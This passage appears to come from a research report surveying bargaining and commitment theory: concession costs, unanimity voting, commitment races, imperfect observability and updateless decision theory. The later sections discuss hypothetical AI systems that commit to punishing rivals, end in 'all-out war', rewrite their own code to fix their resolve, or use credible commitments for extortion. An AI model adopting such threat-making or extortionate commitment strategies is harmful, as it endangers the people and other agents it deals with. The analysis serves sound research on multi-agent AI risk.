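The demands in such an impasse must be more extreme the further away the agreement is. In the example with *k* = 2, each side must demand at least 0.97 when the even split is six periods away, but only 0.60 when it is one period away. If the demands were smaller, one side could profit by accepting the other's terms or by forcing a concession early. This fits a common pattern in negotiations, in which both sides start with aggressive demands and gradually soften them.

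All this assumes that a party may ask for less in a new round without penalty. Dutta's example is the talks between the United States and Canada over Arctic waters from 1985 to 1988. An early public claim to sovereignty left the Canadian negotiators little room for compromise, but in a later round they avoided the issue and did not face the same constraint. Some economists assume instead that a party incurs a penalty whenever its final share is below its first demand. Dutta points out that a very large penalty then turns the game into the one-shot demand game.

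### Costs that rise with time and costs that rarely apply

Backing down may become more expensive as a deadline approaches. In *Multilateral bargaining with concession costs* (Caruana, Einav and Quint, 2005), the parties can change their demands as often as they like before the deadline, but each reduction costs a sum that grows over time. Suppose two identical parties are dividing a dollar. Once a reduction costs more than 50 cents, a party that has asked for 50 cents will never ask for less. Just before that point, an opponent that has asked for more is better off coming down to 50 cents, because otherwise it will get nothing. Both foresee this, so they ask for 50 cents at the start and never pay to change their demands.

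If the parties' costs of conceding differ, the decisive moment is when those costs add up to the whole pie. Each party receives a share equal to its own cost at that moment. If Ann's cost is always one and a half times Bob's, she gets 0.6 and he gets 0.4. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the model may fit New York's failed bid for the 2012 Olympic Games, in which the city, the state, the federal government and private investors had to agree on their contributions by a fixed date. They accept that rising costs are harder to justify when the parties just meet for several rounds of bargaining.

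At the other extreme, a party may almost always be able to back down without penalty. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance that his government would retreat on pensions and labour issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts and labour market liberalisation in return for an €86 billion rescue package. Tatur asks why a government would announce such "red lines" when most observers doubt that it will keep to them, and proposes that even a weak commitment can influence the compromise that follows.

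In Tatur's model, both sides make slightly incompatible proposals and then nearly always settle in between. By the arithmetic of the previous section, if each commitment has a 2% chance of holding, Ann and Bob each demand 0.51 and reach an impasse in 4 cases out of 10,000. German wage talks follow a similar pattern, though with a wider gap. In 2015 the union IG Metall demanded a 5.5% rise in one state, the employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%.

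### Waiting for the other side to give way

The parties may also be unable to buy their release and have to wait until a commitment lapses. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, extend their earlier model to commitments that last beyond one round and decay at random. A party whose commitment has decayed may make a new one. The parties begin with incompatible commitments and agree once one of these decays. This is a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides until one gives way.

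If each side's commitment has a 10% chance of lapsing in any month, the first lapse comes after a little over five months on average. At 50%, the average is less than a month and a half. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that the terms are also more equal when commitments lapse faster. A plausible reason is that a party whose commitment has lapsed need not accept a poor offer if the other side's commitment will probably lapse soon too.

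The delay is unavoidable because Bob is released from his commitment only by chance, so Ann cannot speed up his release by making a moderate demand. In Dutta's repeated game, by contrast, she can induce him to concede by asking for less.

A party can also be reluctant to back down because doing so would reveal that it is not stubborn. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies bargainers who may be irrational, meaning that they make one demand and never change it. A rational bargainer can imitate this behaviour in the hope that the other side will give way. But once Ann asks for less, Bob knows that she is not stubborn, and she can no longer gain by pretending. The prospect of losing her reputation deters her from backing down, as a revocation cost would, although she has made no pledge and signed no contract.

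Abreu and Gul show that this leads to delay when bargainers can make frequent offers, whatever the procedure for making them. The delay disappears as the probability of meeting an irrational bargainer goes to zero. In that limit, if there is a wide enough variety of stubborn types to imitate, each party's share is inversely proportional to its impatience. For example, if Ann discounts the future at 5% a year and Bob at 10%, she gets two thirds of the pie. In a laboratory version, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023, *Bargaining and reputation*) found that subjects imitated the obstinate players the experimenters had introduced.

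### Why a lasting agreement can take longer to reach

How long the parties wait also depends on how much they value the agreement's future benefits. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that first hold out over which of two deals to adopt and then have to keep each other from cheating on it. If they care more about the future, the threat of retaliation deters cheating more, so the deal is easier to enforce. But getting the deal it prefers is also worth more to each state, because it expects to benefit from it for longer, so each has more reason to hold out.

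Suppose a state receives *x* per year under its preferred deal and *y* under the other. While they have no agreement, the states lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ per year, and they discount the future at a rate *r*. If they do not settle immediately, the expected delay is

(*x* − *y*)/(*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

With *x* at 0.6, *y* at 0.4 and both costs at 0.1, the states wait an average of 0.2/*r* years, where *r* is the annual discount rate. The average wait is two years at a discount rate of 10%, four years at 5% and twenty years at 1%.

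More patient states also mind each year of delay less. In the equilibrium where neither concedes at the outset, each expects the same present value as if it had accepted its worse deal immediately. In the example, this is a fifth less than it would expect from tossing a coin between the deals, at every discount rate. Patience therefore lengthens the delay without increasing the states' own expected loss, though others who need the agreement may judge the delay differently.

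Fearon extends the argument to short-lived agreements. Central banks trying to stabilise a currency for a short time have little to gain by holding out, whereas states writing an arms control treaty may expect to live with the terms for decades. By the same reasoning, a clause that reopens the terms after a few years should make the first agreement easier to reach, though the parties would have to negotiate again later. However, the model allows only two deals, and Fearon acknowledges that states can usually divide the gains in many more ways.

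### Paying to leave a deal

A binding agreement can also cause lock-out, if a party later finds a better partner and cannot leave. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts that let either party leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The contracts are meant for software agents that negotiate for different owners. A contract could instead list what happens under every future event, but the list might be impossibly long, and a party might lie about events that only it can observe.

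In the main example, a contractor wants someone to do a task, and a worker is willing to do it. Both expect other offers later. The contractor may find someone else at a price from 0 to 100, and the worker may find another job that pays from 0 to 110, with all amounts in each range equally likely. If they wait, the contractor expects to pay 50 and the worker expects to earn 55. A fully binding contract is therefore impossible, because the worker would want at least 55 and the contractor would pay at most 50.

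Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with an exit penalty of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the worker. The worker decides first whether to leave, and does so if the other job pays more than about 87. The contractor then leaves if the other price is below 22.5, which happens 22.5% of the time. Including penalties, the contractor now expects to pay about 45.8 and the worker expects to earn about 61.7, so both are better off than if they had waited. Sandholm and Lesser also prove that, under fairly general conditions, a suitable contract of this kind is better for both parties than any fully binding one. Roughly, the conditions are that outside offers have limits and that there is some chance of an offer good enough to make leaving worthwhile.

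The parties do not always leave when they should. If the worker has an offer of 80, leaving would earn the worker 60 after the penalty, which is more than the contract price. But the contractor has a 22.5% chance of leaving and paying the worker 30. Staying is therefore worth about 65, so the worker stays. Sometimes both parties would be better off if either of them left, yet each waits for the other to leave and pay the penalty.

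### When impasse becomes delay

An exit penalty is paid to the other party, unlike a loss of face or votes. When a union leader loses her members' trust by settling for less, management does not gain what she loses. Paying the penalty does not reduce the two parties' combined wealth, though a high penalty may still prevent a worthwhile exit.

The loss from incompatible demands also depends on whether the parties can make new ones later. Suppose Ann and Bob again each demand 0.6, which left them with nothing when the demands were binding, but can now back down at a cost of 3 per unit conceded. Accepting the other's demand would bring 0.4 but cost 0.6, so neither does it. If this is their only chance to agree, the loss is permanent despite the right to withdraw. If their demands lapse after the round and they expect an even split in the next one, each loses only 0.05 from the delay when *δ*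 is 0.9, even though neither pays to withdraw.

That chance must still exist after the delay. Suppose Ann and Bob do not mind waiting, but the opportunity has a 10% risk of disappearing each period. Their incentives are the same as when *δ* is 0.9, and each of them again loses 0.05 on average from a one-period delay, but now the loss comes entirely from the one case in ten in which they lose the whole pie.

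A lower revocation cost can make agreement possible even in a single round. If each unit conceded costs 1, a party that backs down keeps 0.2, which is better than nothing. Each would still prefer that the other back down, so they need a shared expectation about who will. If the party that backs down has to compensate the other, none of the pie is wasted, but each has even more reason to wait for the other to do so. Ann and Bob could avoid this standoff by agreeing in advance on what will replace incompatible demands, for instance through verifiable programs that renegotiate on their behalf.

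## Bargaining among three or more parties under unanimity

When two parties bargain, either can block a deal. A larger group can choose whether to give every member that power. The World Trade Organization and NATO usually require unanimous consent on important matters, as does the European Union on taxation and foreign policy. Unanimity protects each member, because a decision that everyone accepts should be a Pareto improvement on the status quo. But it also lets any member hold out for better terms.

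Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, ask how far the unanimity rule is responsible for delays in reaching agreement. They cite cases from NATO, the EU and the WTO. In 2022, Turkey's president publicly objected to the NATO membership bids of Finland and Sweden, which observers interpreted as an attempt to extract concessions from the United States and other allies. Both countries eventually joined, but Sweden had to wait until 2024. Viktor Orbán used similar tactics in the EU and NATO as Hungarian prime minister. In the WTO, opposition from a single member made the organisation miss a December 2002 deadline on its intellectual property rules.

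### How each round works

Their model extends the uncertain commitments of the two-party case to larger groups. Suppose that Ann, Bob and a third party, Carol, are dividing a pie of size 1. Each round runs as follows:

1. The parties simultaneously try to commit to a minimum share. Anyone may also choose not to commit.
2. Each attempt holds with probability *ρ* and otherwise fails, independently of the others. Everyone sees which attempts held.
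3. A draw with equal chances selects one party to propose a division.
4. All three vote. A party whose commitment held must reject any proposal that gives it less than its minimum, and under unanimity one rejection is enough to defeat the proposal.
5. If the proposal fails, all commitments lapse and a new round begins, with payoffs discounted by *δ* as before.

Miettinen and Vanberg call a failed commitment a loophole. For example, a government may insist before a climate summit that each country's effort be proportional to its emissions per person. If it then learns from new data that its own emissions are higher than it thought, it has an excuse to concede more.

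The results below concern stationary equilibria, in which the parties behave the same way in every round regardless of what happened earlier. In an earlier version, Miettinen and Vanberg released the proposer from its own commitment and obtained the same main results.

### Why extreme demands sustain each other

Let *ρ* be 0.5 and *δ* be 0.9. In the most aggressive equilibrium, each party expects about 0.303 from the negotiation as a whole, so waiting for the next round is worth about 0.273. A party with no binding commitment will accept any share of at least that size. If only Ann's commitment holds, she can get at most 0.455, which is what remains after Bob and Carol receive 0.273 each. Each of the three tries to commit to 0.455.

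Ann, Bob and Carol reach a deal if at most one of their commitments holds. Asking for less than 0.455 would help Ann only if it made a deal possible when another party's commitment also held. If Bob's held and Carol's failed, Ann would have to lower her demand to 0.273, which is the same value she would get by waiting. She would gain nothing from the extra deal, and she would give up the chance of getting 0.455 when both of the other commitments fail. If she asked for more than 0.455, no deal would be possible when her commitment held.

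This reasoning applies for any number of parties and any *ρ* between 0 and 1, so under unanimity there is always an equilibrium with delay. With *n* parties, the chance of agreement in each round is the chance that exactly one commitment holds plus the chance that none does:

*nρ*(1 − *ρ*)^(*n* − 1) + (1 − *ρ*)^*n*.

With *ρ* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.9, the size of the group makes a great difference:

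| Parties | Chance of agreement per round | Average number of rounds | Each party's demand | Expected value of the whole pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 19% | 5.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1% | 93 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Ten parties thus lose about 90% of the value to delay. In the deal they finally reach, one party gets 0.92 and each of the others gets less than 0.01.

### When moderate demands are stable

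The parties may also coordinate on moderate demands. If all three commit to one third, they can agree immediately even when every commitment holds. This is an equilibrium only if none of them can gain by asking for a little more.

Suppose Ann raises her demand from 0.333 to 0.367 while *δ* is still 0.9, and her commitment holds. If the other two commitments also hold, there is no deal, and she loses 0.033 because waiting is worth only 0.3 to her. If at least one of the others fails, that party will accept 0.3, and Ann can get the 0.033 this frees up. She gains only when someone else is proposing, because as proposer she would have kept that amount anyway. Her chance of gaining 0.033 is therefore ⅔(1 − *ρ*²), and her chance of losing the same amount is *ρ*². She does better by raising her demand when *ρ*² is below 2/5, or *ρ* is below about 0.63.

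For *n* parties, Miettinen and Vanberg show that an equilibrium without delay exists only if *ρ* is at least

((*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1))^(1/(*n* − 1)).

This threshold is about 0.82 for five parties, 0.92 for ten and 0.97 for 27, the number of EU members. It rises because a greedy party is counting on at least one of the others' commitments to fail, which is more likely in a larger group. If *ρ* is 0.8, the chance that at least one fails is 36% with two other commitments and 87% with nine. The threshold does not depend on *δ*, since greater patience reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally.

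Delay below the threshold may waste little of the value. When *ρ* is 0.1, even the most aggressive equilibrium preserves more than 99% of the value for three parties and about 97% for ten, because most commitments fail. Above the threshold, the parties can avoid delay but may still end up in the aggressive equilibrium, so they face a coordination problem like the one in the Nash demand game.

More frequent meetings could help, because a commitment has less time to fail before each vote. Suppose five parties' commitments each develop a loophole once a year on average. If the parties meet annually, as governments do at the United Nations climate conferences, *ρ* is about 0.37, well below the threshold of 0.82. Monthly meetings would raise it to 0.92. But if the parties remained in the aggressive equilibrium, the average wait for a deal would grow from about two and a half years to more than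 400 years, because four of the five commitments would have to fail in the same month. The calculation assumes that the parties can renew their commitments before every meeting, which Miettinen and Vanberg concede may be unrealistic.

They find their model consistent with the failure of the WTO's Doha round of trade talks after the organisation had grown, and with the stalling of EU decisions in sensitive areas since the 2004 enlargement. This is weak evidence for the role of commitments, since new members also bring more varied interests, and some governments may veto a proposal simply because it would harm them.

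### What changes when one party can be outvoted

In the same model, delay disappears under any rule short of unanimity. It is enough to require the consent of all parties but one.

Suppose that a deal needs only two of three votes, that all three parties have committed to demanding 0.4, and that waiting is worth 0.3 to each. The proposer needs one partner and has no reason to prefer either. If Ann lowers her demand to 0.39, a proposer choosing between her and a party that still demands 0.4 will choose her. Bob and Carol have the same incentive to undercut. Demands fall until they reach 0.3, since no party accepts less than the value of waiting. Commitments then have no effect, and the parties agree in the first round.

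The proposer gets 0.7, the chosen partner 0.3 and the third party nothing. If ten parties need nine votes, the proposer gets 0.28, eight others get 0.09 each and one gets nothing. Everyone still expects 0.1 on average, because all ten are equally likely to propose and equally likely to be left out.

Outside the model, a party may be left out repeatedly. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) studies groups whose members would receive different amounts if the talks broke down. A higher amount always raises a member's expected payoff under unanimity, but it can lower the payoff under other rules, because the others must offer that member more to win its agreement and may leave it out instead.

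An outvoted party can also end up worse off than before the decision. Suppose a project is worth 1 in total to Ann and Bob but causes pollution that costs Carol 1.5. Ann and Bob can outvote her and gain, although the group as a whole loses 0.5. If Carol had a veto, she could block the project, and Ann and Bob's gain would be too small to compensate her for accepting it. Miettinen and Vanberg leave such harms out of their model. Using terms from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, they describe the choice of voting rule as a trade-off between the "external costs" of decisions imposed on a minority and the "decision costs" of delay.

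The EU's usual form of qualified majority voting requires 55% of member states with 65% of the population, so it can override a large minority. Miettinen and Vanberg cite a confidential 2020 survey of diplomatic sources, which concluded that only six member states supported extending qualified majority voting. They suggest that governments might find an all-but-one rule more acceptable, because it would stop a single member from blocking a decision but still let any two do so.

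In *Legislative Bargaining with Private Information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) study bargaining without commitments, where a proposer does not know how much two other parties would receive without a deal. Both parties have more reason to appear hard to satisfy under unanimity than when the proposer needs only one of their votes. Delay is also more likely under unanimity, except under very restrictive conditions. They explain that a proposer who needs only one vote will often find it best to secure it immediately.

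Delay can be worthwhile, however, if the pie may grow. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) shows that parties under majority rule may settle too early because they fear exclusion from a later deal. Under unanimity nobody has that fear, so it does not cause parties to settle too early. The paper's experiments strongly supported this prediction, although subjects under majority rule shared more equally than expected and therefore waited more often.

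### Committing one after another

Changing the timing of commitments may also avoid the delay while keeping every party's veto. In Hang and Wen's *On Unanimity Bargaining with Commitment* (2026), the parties attempt their commitments in a random order, and each sees whether the earlier attempts held before making its own. The model has only one stationary equilibrium, in which the parties agree immediately. This remains true if they differ in patience, in the reliability of their commitments or in their chances of becoming the proposer.

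Suppose again that *δ* is 0.9 and each of three parties expects one third on average, so waiting is worth 0.3. Ann comes first and tries to commit to 0.4, which leaves 0.3 each for Bob and Carol. If her commitment holds, Bob can see that demanding more than 0.3 would only prevent a deal. If it fails, he can try to commit to 0.4 himself, and if he fails too, Carol can try. The first party to succeed gets the 0.4 that the proposer would otherwise have taken, and the others settle for 0.3.

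Hang and Wen conclude that the delay comes from simultaneous commitments, not from unanimity itself. Miettinen and Vanberg, by contrast, report that when three parties commit in sequence, an equilibrium without delay exists only if *ρ* is high enough. The results probably differ because in Miettinen and Vanberg's model nobody learns which commitments held until everyone has tried to commit.

If Bob knows only that Ann has tried to commit to 0.4, he loses nothing by making the same demand. If her commitment holds, he can accept her terms and get 0.3, or wait, which is worth the same to him. If it fails, his own demand may earn him 0.4. Ann can deter him only if she leaves him more than 0.3, so that he would lose something from a clash, and if her commitment is likely enough to hold.

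In practice, the outcome of each attempt must be clear before the next party commits. A parliamentary vote on a negotiating mandate might meet this condition, since the mandate either passes or fails on a known date. A leader's public pledge probably would not, because its force depends on public opinion, which may shift until the final vote. Ann must also know the least the others would accept. If Bob would refuse anything below 0.35, her commitment to 0.4 would prevent a deal in that round.

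The parties must also keep to the order. In the example, the first to succeed gets 0.4 instead of 0.3, and if *δ* were 0.5, it would get 0.67 instead of 0.17. The chair of a summit could draw lots for the order, but could not easily stop governments from making public pledges weeks beforehand. If several governments did this at about the same time, they would again be committing without knowing whose commitments would hold.

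## Who commits first, and what the other side can see

Governments that make public pledges weeks before a summit are competing to commit first. In Chicken, the player who first commits to holding out gets 80 units and leaves the other 20, provided the other learns of the commitment in time. Ann and Bob therefore each want to commit first, and each also has some reason to avoid finding out what the other has done.

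### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how agents behave when they care only about consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, even a malicious one, because it ignores how its present options came about. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control whoever commits later.

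Who commits first depends on which commitments each agent knows about when it makes its own, not on the dates. If Ann commits in March and Bob hasn't heard about it by May, her commitment has no influence on what he does then. All the agents would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each gains individually by committing sooner, when it knows less.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems of human-level generality separately resolve to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

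The two standards can clash. Suppose Ann has no use for more than 50 of the 100 units, while Bob values all of them. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. Ann could get at most 50 and Bob at most 100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him twice as much as her, or about 67 to her 33. If Ann insists on the Nash solution and Bob on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to about 117, and each sees the other as the bully. They would have avoided the conflict if they had shared either standard.

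Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they have become wise in the relevant ways. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but this may not hold for AI systems. An AI system, unlike a person, might be able to take on a lifelong resolve at will by altering its code, and some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo calls these claims "weakly held" and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

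The ability to make credible commitments can also build trust. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that credibly commits to erasing any private information it receives. It calls such commitments "dual-use" because they also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

### A delay before the other side finds out

Being first is useful only if the news arrives before the other side commits too. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the literature. Suppose Ann and Bob each get chances to commit at random moments, at an average rate of *λ* per day. Each takes the first chance to demand 80, unless news of the other's commitment has already arrived. The news takes *L* days. Whoever commits first, the other then has *L* days in which to commit unaware, and the probability of this is

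1 − exp(−*λL*).

If the second party commits unaware, both get nothing. Otherwise the first gets 80 and the second 20.

| *λL* | Second party commits unaware | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 30.3 |
| 1 | 63% | 18.4 |
| 2 | 86% | 6.8 |

If chances to commit come once every ten days on average, *λL* is 0.1 when news takes a day and 1 when it takes ten days. Very fast commitments are no more dangerous than slow ones if news travels proportionally faster.

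Each party also has a reason to raise its rate, though both end up worse off if both do. Starting from *λL* = 0.1, suppose Ann doubles her rate. She is then first in two thirds of cases, and her average payoff rises from 45.2 to 53.7, while Bob's falls to 33.9. Bob can recover some of this loss by doubling his own rate. Each is then first in half of cases, as before, but collisions have risen from 10% to 18% and both average 40.9.

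In the illustration, neither party ever passes up a chance to commit. *Brook no compromise* (Yao 2024) studies two groups that have a reason to hold back. Both want to replace a status quo they dislike, but they prefer different reforms, and chances to commit arrive at random, as in the illustration. A "hard" group would rather keep the status quo than accept the other's reform, while a "soft" group would accept it. Neither group knows whether the other is hard or soft.

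Hard groups commit at the first chance. Soft groups wait, because the longer the other side stays silent, the more likely it is to be soft as well. They cannot wait forever, since the other side may commit first. But a soft group that commits too early may find itself facing a hard one, and the status quo then remains even though the soft group would have accepted the other side's reform. Yao's example is the 2017 attempt by Republican leaders to repeal part of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. They brought a bill to the floor believing that the party's ultraconservative Freedom Caucus would support it, and had to withdraw it when the caucus withheld its votes.

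Leaks reduce the number of such mistakes. If a leak reveals that Ann's group is soft, Bob's group will commit at its first chance whether it is hard or soft. Ann then can't infer its type from its silence, so she learns more slowly and waits longer. Her group is less likely to get its preferred reform, but the talks are less likely to fail. Yao assumes that the other side sees a commitment at once and must answer immediately, so, unlike in the illustration, two groups cannot each commit without knowing that the other has.

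### Seeing a commitment imperfectly

The other side may learn of a commitment promptly but inaccurately. Bagwell (1995) argues in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight error in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first.

In the following example, Bob decides whether to invest in a venture, and Ann decides whether to share the proceeds or grab them. The payoffs, listed with Ann's first, are from *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013), but the story is added here.

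| | Bob invests | Bob withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann grabs** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a commitment, Ann does better by grabbing than by sharing, whether or not Bob invests. Bob therefore withholds, and each gets 1. If Ann can commit to sharing and Bob sees the commitment clearly, he invests and each gets 3 instead of 1.

Now suppose Bob misreads Ann's choice 1% of the time. If he were certain she had chosen to share, he would dismiss any sign of grabbing as a misreading and invest anyway. But then she could grab and get 7. So there is no equilibrium in which she always shares, and the only equilibrium in which neither randomises is the one where each gets 1.

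Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, object that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. The example also has an equilibrium in which Ann shares 99% of the time. Bob invests whenever she appears to share, and about a third of the time when she appears to grab. Because she does sometimes grab, he has to take apparent grabbing seriously, and this keeps her sharing most of the time. Both get nearly 3. More generally, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find that when errors are small, at least one outcome of the game without errors almost always survives, at least approximately. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players, so real players may also be less sensitive to error than his argument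 implies.

In Chicken, by contrast, it is still an equilibrium for Ann to hold out and Bob to yield. But if Bob is sure that Ann will yield, he can dismiss signs of her commitment as errors and hold out himself, and she then has to yield. That could not happen if he saw her commitment perfectly. When he might misread it, moving first no longer guarantees her the larger share, though she may still get it.

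In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) considers claims that consist of actions, as when Ann builds on an island that Bob also claims. Bob must estimate how much she has taken, then decide whether to accept it or fight. If he always accepted, Ann would claim so much that he would be better off fighting, so he must fight some of the time. In every equilibrium in which he sometimes accepts, she claims exactly the whole pie, which leaves him indifferent between accepting and fighting. In the best of these equilibria, he fights whenever his estimate exceeds a cutoff.

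When Bob's errors follow a normal distribution, Wolitzky's condition for the cutoff gives the risk of conflict. Ann and Bob fight in about 0.3% of cases if the standard deviation of the error is 1% of the pie, about 4.5% if it is 10%, and about 30% if it is 50%. Both would gain if Ann could claim slightly less and prove it. Telling Bob that her claim is modest does not help, because he has no reason to believe her.

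If they repeat the game, the outcome depends on whether Ann can see what Bob saw. If she can, they may both recognize a limit on her claims. When she appears to have exceeded it and he does nothing, both know that deterrence has failed, which gives him a reason to respond and her a reason to claim less. Wolitzky shows that if only Bob knows what he saw, a large class of strategies cannot deter her from claiming the whole pie, although patient parties can make fights rare.

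### Refusing to look

Wolitzky finds that when both parties make claims, a party does better if the other side sees its claims clearly and if it sees the other side's claims less clearly. A firm may therefore benefit from skilled lawyers who write its offers and a chief executive who is too busy to study the replies. Schelling similarly argued that if a party is known to be unavailable for messages, the other side's commitment cannot deter it from making its own.

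A party may also choose not to check what the other side has done because checking has a cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first mover leads to the same payoffs as if observation were impossible. If Bob already expects Ann to keep to her commitment, he won't bear that cost, and Ann then has no reason to keep to it.

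*Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why a party might refuse to look at the other side's commitment even if looking took no time or effort. Suppose Ann and Bob bargain through programs, which are verifiable rules for choosing their demands. Bob can inspect Ann's program on a trusted server before he chooses his own. If he looks, he probably intends to adapt to what he finds, so Ann has a reason to make her program demand more from Bob if he has looked.

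Suppose Ann's program would demand 80 if Bob looked at it, leaving him 20. If he commits to 50 without looking, he gets 50 if her program demands at most 50 from a party that did not look, and nothing otherwise. He does better on average by not looking if he thinks the chance of getting the 50 is above 40%. Ann can reason the same way about Bob's program. They may therefore make incompatible demands even when each could have learned of the other's commitment without delay, because both chose not to look.

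DiGiovanni uses this argument to question the usual assumption that bargainers will reach an equilibrium. An equilibrium requires each party to be right about the other's strategy, but here a party may gain by not learning that strategy, so its beliefs may well be wrong. It could try to infer the other's plans from past behaviour. DiGiovanni doubts that this would be reliable, because the earlier cases may have involved lower stakes and the other party may have changed its beliefs since then.

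Even if both parties follow the same theory of rational choice, they may still end up in conflict because they model the problem differently or notice different evidence. DiGiovanni concludes that even very capable bargainers have no guarantee of avoiding conflict, not that conflict is inevitable or rational.

### The phase before bargaining

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, also by DiGiovanni, builds these choices into a model with two phases. The bargaining phase starts at time *T*, when each agent first knows exactly which program the other has committed to. The programs then produce demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If not, each follows the policy it chose for that case, which may be to leave the resource alone or to fight.

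No outside deadline fixes *T*. It depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's. At any moment before that, an agent can do one of three things:

1. **Commit.** It can bind itself to a single program or only to some constraints on its later choice. It tries to make these verifiable and to inform the other agent, possibly with a delay.
2. **Open or close an information channel.** Through this channel it learns whether the other agent has made a credible commitment.
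3. **Prepare.** It can think further, or develop better ways to make commitments or control information.

A partial commitment lets an agent secure some influence early without settling everything while it knows little. For example, a developer could publish strong norms of impartiality in bargaining as part of an auditable specification of how its AI system should behave. An agent could also hand its remaining decisions to a successor that will follow a particular theory of choice. Whether a partial commitment reduces the risk of a collision depends on its content. An early promise never to accept less than 60 is a partial commitment, but if both sides make it, they can't reach any agreement.

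Closing a channel can serve a similar purpose. Suppose Ann wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet bind herself to it. Bob might meanwhile commit to a high demand, but only if he expects his commitment to influence her. Ann can show him that it won't by closing her channel. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might do the same. A revision of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* from 26 June 2026 adds that a program's behavior can depend on whether the other agent inspected it before choosing its own program, so an agent may be penalized for keeping its channel open.

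The model leaves out private information, partly credible commitments, reputation and the choices of human developers. It also assigns no probabilities to collisions, so it helps identify ways agents can fail to agree but not how often they will fail.

Waiting to prepare can also lose an agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty. Suppose Ann and Bob do not know which of them will control the 100 units, and both would rather have 50 for certain than gamble on everything or nothing. They can agree today to share equally. If they wait until they learn that Ann has control, she will no longer have a reason to sign.

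### Updateless decision theory

If agents race to commit first because they give in to commitments they learn about, one remedy might be to stop giving in. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it knows now.

The standard example is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads loses $100 by paying and gains nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

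In Chicken, an updateless Ann who judged at the outset that holding out was the best policy will still hold out after learning that Bob has committed. If Bob understands this, he gains nothing by committing before her.

When both sides are updateless, each acts on the beliefs it started with, so both hold out if each initially expected the other to yield. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments all at once. Agents therefore have a reason to do it as soon as possible, when their beliefs are least informed, and the race to make commitments becomes an earlier race to fix the beliefs on which they depend. No real agent can instantly work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it also has to decide how long to think before becoming updateless. It might even avoid thinking about the other side, in case it discovers a reason to give in.

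The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this picture in a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this but replied that the agent still has to decide in advance which information may change its actions. Letting more information affect its actions helps it avoid collisions but also gives others more ways to pressure it. The right balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

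Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem by itself. Greater intelligence makes an agent better at turning matter into computers, but not at beating a copy of itself at Go. Bargaining may be more like the Go game, because agents get better at exploiting each other as they get better at cooperating. Cooperation may improve faster than exploitation, but Soto regards that as an additional assumption.

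Another commenter suggested a compromise in which agents respond to the results of their own calculations but stay updateless about what they observe. Thinking longer would then never put an agent at a disadvantage. Soto objected that the line between calculation and observation is blurred, and that other agents might not respect it.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) deals with possibilities that an agent had not conceived of when it chose its policy. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it asks what it should have believed at the outset had it known of the possibility, and adopts the policy that would have been best given those beliefs.

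The proposal's main example is a game of Chicken in which Bob can predict Ann's policy. With this report's earlier payoffs, an ordinary Bob yields if he predicts that Ann will always hold out, so she expects to get 80. She then sees him hold out and realises for the first time that he might be a "crazy" type that never yields. If she should have given this type an initial probability of *p*, always holding out would have been worth 80(1 − *p*) on average, while a policy of yielding whenever Bob holds out would have been worth 20 against either type. An open-minded Ann therefore yields if *p* is above 0.75 and otherwise keeps holding out.

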